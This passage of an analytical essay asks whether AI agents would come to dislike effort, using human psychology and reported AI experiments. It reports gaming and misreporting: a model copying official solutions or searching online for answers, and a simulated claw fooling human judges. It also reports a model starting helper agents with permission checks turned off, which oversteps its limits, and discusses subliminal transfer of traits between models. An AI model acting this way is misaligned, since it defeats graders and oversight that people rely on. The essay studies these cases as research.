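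They can't have based their choices on a conscious calculation about pay. But the training may have left them expecting rewards for effort, and that expectation might fade if effort went unrewarded for long enough, just as a rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer brings food. Only a much longer period without rewards could show whether they had come to value effort for its own sake.

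*Breaking Procrastination Down* reports a more recent experiment in which some people received encouraging feedback as they completed each small part of a task. They found the effort more rewarding than others did, but did not report trying harder. The paper attributes this to the feedback reviving old associations between effort and reward, since a single session is too short for much new learning.

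David and colleagues found no clear sign that people dislike effort less after schools and employers have rewarded them for thinking for years. Effort was about as closely associated with unpleasant feelings among university-educated people and experienced workers as among others, although only 58 of the 358 tasks came with information about experience. The association was weaker in studies from Asia, perhaps because many pupils there spend long hours on schoolwork, or because the words for effort and annoyance suggest different things in other languages.

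So training can probably give effort a value that competes with people's dislike of it, but there is little evidence that it removes the dislike. An agent could likewise keep disliking effort but stop acting on the dislike, because training had given it a stronger reason to work. In all these experiments, somebody else decided on the training, so they show that outsiders can change how much effort people choose to make, but not whether people would choose that change for themselves.

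### Wanting to want to work

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to describe such a choice in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People can have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt illustrates with three drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the desire to stay clean to win. A willing addict is content with the craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should win.

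The same distinctions apply to people lying on a sofa, even though they all look the same. An unwilling idler wishes the desire to get up were stronger and would take a pill to strengthen it. A willing idler would refuse the pill. A wanton might accept or refuse it depending on mood, so that choice would be little help in predicting the next one.

Frankfurt adds that wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it. Similarly, a novelist writing about a workaholic might want to know what the urge to work all night feels like and still want to go to bed early.

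Surveys suggest that many people are lazier than they want to be. Hudson and Roberts (2014), in *Goals to Change Personality Traits*, asked people how they would like their personalities to change, and the great majority wanted to be more conscientious, which means more organised, reliable and hard-working. If respondents meant what they said, many of them would choose to be less lazy.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people which abilities they would take a drug to improve. People were much more willing to improve their memory than to change traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt in company. This suggests that people might give up laziness more readily if they regard it as an obstacle than if they regard it as part of themselves. But the reluctance to change fundamental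 traits may be easy to overcome. It disappeared when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were.

People who want to be more conscientious also may not want to lose their dislike of effort. They may want a tidy desk or a finished tax return, and be just as happy if somebody else did the work. Wanting to concentrate better does not imply wanting to work more either, since someone who concentrates better can finish earlier and have more free time.

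Two imaginary pills would distinguish these wishes. One makes people enjoy work, so they do ten more hours of it a week. The other lets them do their present work in half the time without strain, but doesn't change their attitude to work. An unwilling idler has a reason to take the first pill. A willing idler would refuse it but should gladly take the second. Asking people whether they would like to be more conscientious doesn't distinguish the two kinds of idler.

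People may also answer as they think a good person would. David and colleagues cite research across several cultures in which observers took effort as a sign of moral character, and note that Islam and Protestantism both praise hard work. Someone who has heard all their life that idleness is shameful may say they want to be industrious without having thought much about it.

People who praise hard work still choose the easier deck when nothing depends on it, but the experiments can't show that their survey answers are insincere. A person can give in to a desire without approving of it, as an unwilling addict does when taking the drug. A better test would be to offer people a real change to their aversion to effort that nobody else would find out about. This would remove most of the reason to give a respectable answer.

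Some people have defended idleness after careful thought. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that four hours of work a day should be enough, and that the belief in the virtue of work does great harm. Economists usually treat leisure as a good that people get by giving up income, and Kool and Botvinick (2014) apply the same idea to the choice between mental work and rest. The long fall in working hours fits this view.

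The same person can hold both attitudes. Someone may want to practise the piano more diligently and also want a shorter working week, and neither wish requires disliking or enjoying effort as such. People are therefore not uniformly for or against laziness. This makes it plausible that, on reflection, some people would get rid of their dislike of effort and others would keep it, which is a problem for any view that every intelligent agent must end up the same way.

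### What people cannot tell us about other minds

Armstrong's argument from human goals requires only one person who dislikes effort for its own sake, but the experiments don't show that anyone does. Opportunity costs could explain the choices between decks, and a dislike of strain could explain the unpleasant feelings. A defender of the second view can still use the argument, but needs an example of a person who would prefer less effort even if work were painless and they had nothing better to do.

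The human dislike of effort also comes from evolved bodies. Computer chips don't contain whatever chemical turns out to influence a tired person's choices. An AI may learn to imitate lazy people from their writing, or acquire a penalty on effort from its training, but it would be lazy for different reasons, and we couldn't infer how strongly it dislikes effort from how strongly people do.

People also have limited ability to change themselves. Someone who wants to be less lazy can set deadlines, drink coffee or try to build better habits, but most of these methods take some of the effort that the person dislikes. Suppose that becoming industrious would be worth 150 units to someone by their present standards, but that retraining themselves would take 200 units of effort. They will stay lazy, and so may millions of others in the same position. An agent that could make the same change with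 1 unit of effort would make it. The fact that people stay lazy is therefore weak evidence that an agent able to edit its own goals would stay lazy too.

People's inability to get rid of their laziness also makes their contentment with it hard to interpret. Someone who says they are happy being lazy has never been offered a reliable way to stop. They might refuse it, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, or they might discover that they had only been making the best of something they couldn't change.

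## What trained AI models show

Developers can change how hard an AI model works by retraining it, and users can often do so with a single setting. This makes models easier to experiment on than people, whose dislike of effort nobody can switch off. It also makes models' behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that does little may only be doing what it was trained or instructed to do.

### How developers set effort

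Current models usually reason in text before they answer, so a simple way to reduce their work is to make them write less. In reinforcement learning, developers can do this with a length penalty, which lowers the model's score on each attempt for every token it uses.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, short attempts of 2,000 tokens are right 80% of the time, and long attempts of 10,000 tokens are right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, short attempts average 0.78 and long ones 0.80, so training favours long attempts. Doubling the penalty changes the averages to 0.76 and 0.70, so training favours short ones.

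The trainers' scoring includes the penalty, which looks like an effort term, but the model's goals may not include it. Training of this kind could leave a model with a habit of writing less, a wish for high scores, or an intrinsic dislike of long work, any of which would shorten its answers.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods developers use to control a model's effort. Kimi K3's developers penalise attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. Inkling's developers combine a penalty per token with an effort value that can vary continuously. The open model gpt-oss learned in training to follow keywords for the effort level. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out, which reveals nothing about what the model would prefer.

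A low-effort mode that a user can turn off with one setting is at most the kind of surface patch that *If Anyone Builds It* predicts. Still, these penalties show that companies have a commercial reason to discourage some kinds of excess work. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic even recommends running Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. But customers who want the same result for less money don't want a model that is content with a worse result.

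### What changes at higher effort

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort settings on mathematics problems, science questions and two sets of computing tasks, keeping the tasks and instructions the same. At higher settings, the models usually solved more problems overall, but they also used far more computing on problems they could solve at any setting.

On one set of easy software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at the highest setting tested. Each task took about 15 model calls at low effort and 28 at the highest. Across all the models and tasks, the largest increase in cost was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that a model can leave unspent.

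An agent that wanted to avoid work would leave the budget unused whenever it could. These models could solve the problems with little work, but at high settings they did more than they needed to. They may have treated a high setting as a request to be thorough. So the result doesn't rule out a weak dislike of effort, but if the models have one, a single setting is enough to outweigh it.

Much of the extra work is checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average number of times it planned, ran or confirmed a check rose from 6.6 at the lowest setting to 12.3 at the highest. The pink-car agent also keeps checking a finished job, but the user's choice of setting affects how long Sonnet 5 keeps checking.

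Turning reasoning off doesn't always save work either. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. Someone who counted only reasoning tokens would find the model lazy, even though it took more steps and cost more to run.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could judge in advance how much effort a task needed. They gave each model a task description and told it to choose the lowest effort setting that would be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This suggests that the models lack a skill lazy agents need, since it is hard to do the least work a task requires without knowing how much that is. The test doesn't show how much effort the models would choose freely, because they were told to pick the lowest sufficient setting.

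A system can avoid unnecessary work even if the model inside it has no disposition to do so. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that starts every task at the lowest setting and repeats the task at the highest setting only if an outside check finds a mistake. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on the terminal tasks from 76.1% to 83.0% and cut the cost by 8.7%.

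Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. On another set of programming tasks, Sonnet 5 succeeded 59.0% of the time under this rule and 64.2% of the time with up to two attempts at high effort, but the second method cost 60% more. In both cases the researchers' rule determined when to stop, so the savings are not evidence of the model's goals.

### Editing code that needs no edit

A more direct test of laziness is to give an agent a job that somebody has already done. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave AI programming agents 200 reports of software bugs that no longer existed. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though the agents could add tests or comments. The five models tested, which are older than today's best, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

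An agent that wanted to do as little as possible should have done well on these tasks, since the correct response was to leave the code alone. More reasoning barely helped the models do that. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at the highest setting. The total increase was about nine tasks in 200. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at its highest setting, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

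The wording of the instructions mattered much more:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaves the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini leaves the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

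Failing to notice that the bug was gone explains only part of this. In 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged at some point that the bug had already been fixed. The difference was that the fourth instruction made it acceptable to leave the code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that models learn to make changes because most of their training tasks require them. If so, the needless edits come from habit or a mistaken idea of success, and the models need not like work to make them.

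Making needless edits may sometimes have been easier than investigating the bug. Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 30% of the runs where it made needless changes. It checked the project's history in 64% of the first group and 31% of the second. So the study is good evidence against a general preference for doing nothing, but weaker evidence against a reluctance to investigate.

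The agents also did too little when the code still needed work. Another 150 cases started with a faulty repair by a weaker model. Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. The instruction that had prevented needless edits raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

A model that mistakes a faulty repair for a good one has no reason to continue, even if it is willing to work, so its stopping early looks like laziness. To tell whether a model stopped out of laziness or because it missed the remaining fault, researchers could point out the fault and see whether the model then repaired it.

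### Does training reward cheap cheating?

Training could still encourage a less obvious kind of laziness. Computing is expensive and customers dislike waiting, so developers prefer models that get good results with little computing. But they can't always tell whether a result is as good as it looks. If a model can earn the same score with less computing by faking the work, training will favour faking it.

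In one case, developers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The system instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if the claw was grasping the ball. This was easier to learn than grasping the ball, and the human judges could not tell the difference.

Saving effort is only part of what makes cheating attractive. Suppose honest work passes a test half the time and uses 10 units of computing, while a shortcut passes 90% of the time and uses 2 units. A pass scores 1, and each unit of computing subtracts 0.02. Honest work then averages 0.30 and the shortcut 0.86. If graders give no credit for the shortcuts they catch, they must catch about 62% of them before honest work scores better. If computing were free, they would still have to catch about 44%. A model may therefore learn to cheat mainly because cheating passes more often,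 and it may put a lot of effort into cheating.

GPT-5.6-sol seems to be an example. In Sun and colleagues' software tasks, the official solution was often still in the project's history. The model looked it up in 16% of tasks at low effort and in 75% at the highest effort setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model at the highest effort setting still tried to find answers online in 68% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77% to 59%.

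In one task, GPT-5.6-sol first wrote its own repair at the highest reasoning setting. It then found the official repair, copied it over its own and checked that the two files matched. This took 27 steps and cost $1.00. With reasoning turned off, the model solved the task in 15 steps for $0.19, without looking up the answer. A model that cheated to save effort would have copied the official repair at the start or kept the one it had already written.

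These percentages come from only 44 tasks, and other shortcuts may well save work. But a model that does extra work to make a good score more certain might also work very hard at something more harmful if its score depended on it. The example therefore weakens a reassuring conclusion people might draw from the argument about cheating, that an AI that cuts corners would find taking over the world far too much trouble.

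Developers have reported models doing both too little work and too much. *Section 5* of an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview mentions several cases in which the model gave up on a task, citing its difficulty. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic found that the model of that name, released in July, made solutions too elaborate and did unproductive checking. These nearly opposite faults, in models from the same company a few months apart, make it unlikely that greater ability by itself pushes models steadily towards laziness.

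### Which tasks models prefer

Anthropic also tests which tasks its models choose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes two such tests. In the first, researchers wrote groups of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty, but were otherwise as similar as possible. They measured how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of others. In the second, the model chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,640 realistic ones. The researchers ranked the tasks from these choices, much as chess organisations rank players from the results of their games.

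Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks, though the preference weakened for the hardest ones. It had much stronger preferences for tasks that were harmless, that called for invention, and that let it influence the outcome. Its 20 most preferred tasks included urgent requests and difficult mathematics. Its 20 least preferred tasks involved harm such as sabotage and harassment.

Preference for difficulty seems to have changed from model to model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found a weak preference for easier tasks. *Task Preferences*, from the same outside summary as the reports of giving up, puts the correlation between difficulty and preference at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for Mythos Preview, the highest of the six models tested, so difficulty accounted for between a sixth and a third of the variation in its preferences. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November report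 on Mythos 5.2 contained few surprises about model welfare, the part of these reports that covers preferences.

These results are evidence against the idea that capable models naturally favour easy work. But a model that disliked effort might still choose a hard, short task, such as a riddle, over an easy, long one, such as copying out a telephone directory. To measure a model's attitude to effort, researchers would have to vary the amount of work while keeping the task's difficulty and interest the same, and have the model do the tasks it chose.

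It is also uncertain how consistent the model's choices are. Its likes and dislikes overlapped substantially with those of its predecessor, Mythos 5, which suggests that they are not just noise. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a consistency score of 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. But that score covers the model's answers in interviews about its own situation, not its choices between tasks.

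In those interviews, the model asked for things like consultation about its training and a way to end abusive conversations. Anthropic doesn't list a wish for less work among the model's views. The model also said in 94% of its replies that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic says it can't yet separate the effects of the model's character, its tone and its awareness of being tested.

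Even a perfectly consistent preference could come from training, and that wouldn't make it less real. But we can't tell from a model's choice between two tasks whether it likes hard work or habitually picks whatever a keen assistant would pick.

### What models pass on to other models

If AI systems help to train their successors, a lazy model might pass on its laziness without anyone intending it. Developers already pass on some working habits deliberately. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained several specialist models with different length penalties, then trained the final model to imitate them. Anthropic reports that the training data for Fable 5.1 included text generated by other models.

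Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes shows the same preference, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

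Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open Qwen model. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model. Reading the training data would not reveal the trait, because it seems to leave only statistical traces in the numbers.

The students may also acquire traits that the teacher was not meant to pass on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's numbers often makes related traits more likely too, and that traits fall into clear clusters. A student of a lazy teacher might therefore become brief or careless instead of lazy. The paper measures how much more likely an answer becomes compared with the student's original model, so a large increase can still have little practical effect. For example, if an answer's probability triples from 1% to 3%, the student still gives a different answer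 97% of the time.

It is unclear how widely the effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that reduces the computation needed for training by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. If that is right, the effect might not occur when developers retrain a whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, which makes the results for its models harder to explain.

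Subliminal learning could interfere with a lazy agent's plan to build a harder-working successor. If the agent wrote the training data itself, the successor might inherit some of its laziness and do less work than the agent wanted. An industrious agent could pass on its industriousness in the same way. Because this inheritance would be accidental, it is not evidence of what either agent would choose for its successor.

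Preferences for cats or particular colours are also poor proxies for laziness. Such a preference need not affect how a model writes a list of numbers, but laziness could make the list shorter or more repetitive, and the student could copy that. To test whether laziness passes on subliminally, researchers would have to keep the length and quality of the lists the same for lazy and ordinary teachers, then compare how hard the two groups of students worked on unrelated tasks. They should also try students built on a different base model from the teacher's, to see whether laziness passes only between related models.

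Anthropic's monitoring has also found that, in very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that it did this to finish the user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own. Laziness doesn't seem to have been the reason, but these cases are closer to the hard-working servant because they show that an agent can start helpers that lack some of the restraints people intended.

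### Telling a preference from a habit

To study laziness, researchers could take two copies of the same model and train one with a length penalty until it reliably did less work than the other. They would then test both in situations the training had not covered, where a habit, a wish for reward and a final dislike of effort should lead to different behaviour.

Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince some copies of a model that graders now reward long, thorough work. If the model had kept its work short to earn reward, those copies should then work longer.

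Next, the researchers could offer the model a way to save effort that it had never encountered. For example, reading a 200-token note might save it 5,000 tokens of work later. A model with only a habit of stopping early might ignore the note, but one with the goal of keeping its total effort low should read it. The penalised copy might have learned to look for such savings, so the researchers would need to use several that were very different from anything in its training.

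Finally, researchers could offer to retrain the model to work hard without hesitation, and then honor its choice. The retraining would take no effort from the model. A model that dislikes effort for its own sake should still refuse, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

| Reason the model does little | Graders now reward long work | A short note would save a lot of work | Offer of retraining to work harder |
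|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still does little on familiar kinds of task | Often ignores the note | No stable preference |
| Wish for reward | Works longer | Reads it if saving effort earns reward | Accepts if it expects more reward |
| Final dislike of effort | Still does little unless it values the reward more | Reads it | Refuses |

No single column would be conclusive. A model might refuse the retraining because it resists every change, so the researchers should also offer to change something unrelated, such as its favourite animal. It might also refuse because it is playing a lazy person, in which case it should refuse less often when given a different character to play. If it suspects a test, its answers might not reflect what it would do otherwise. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, so reading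 that reasoning might not reveal the suspicion.

The same experiment could test whether the dislike of effort still restrains what the model does. Researchers could let the model hand its work to ten helpers that were not lazy, and measure how much computing all eleven used together. They could also let it choose the training data for its successor, then measure how hard the successor worked. Even a model that refused every offer to change itself might fail both tests.
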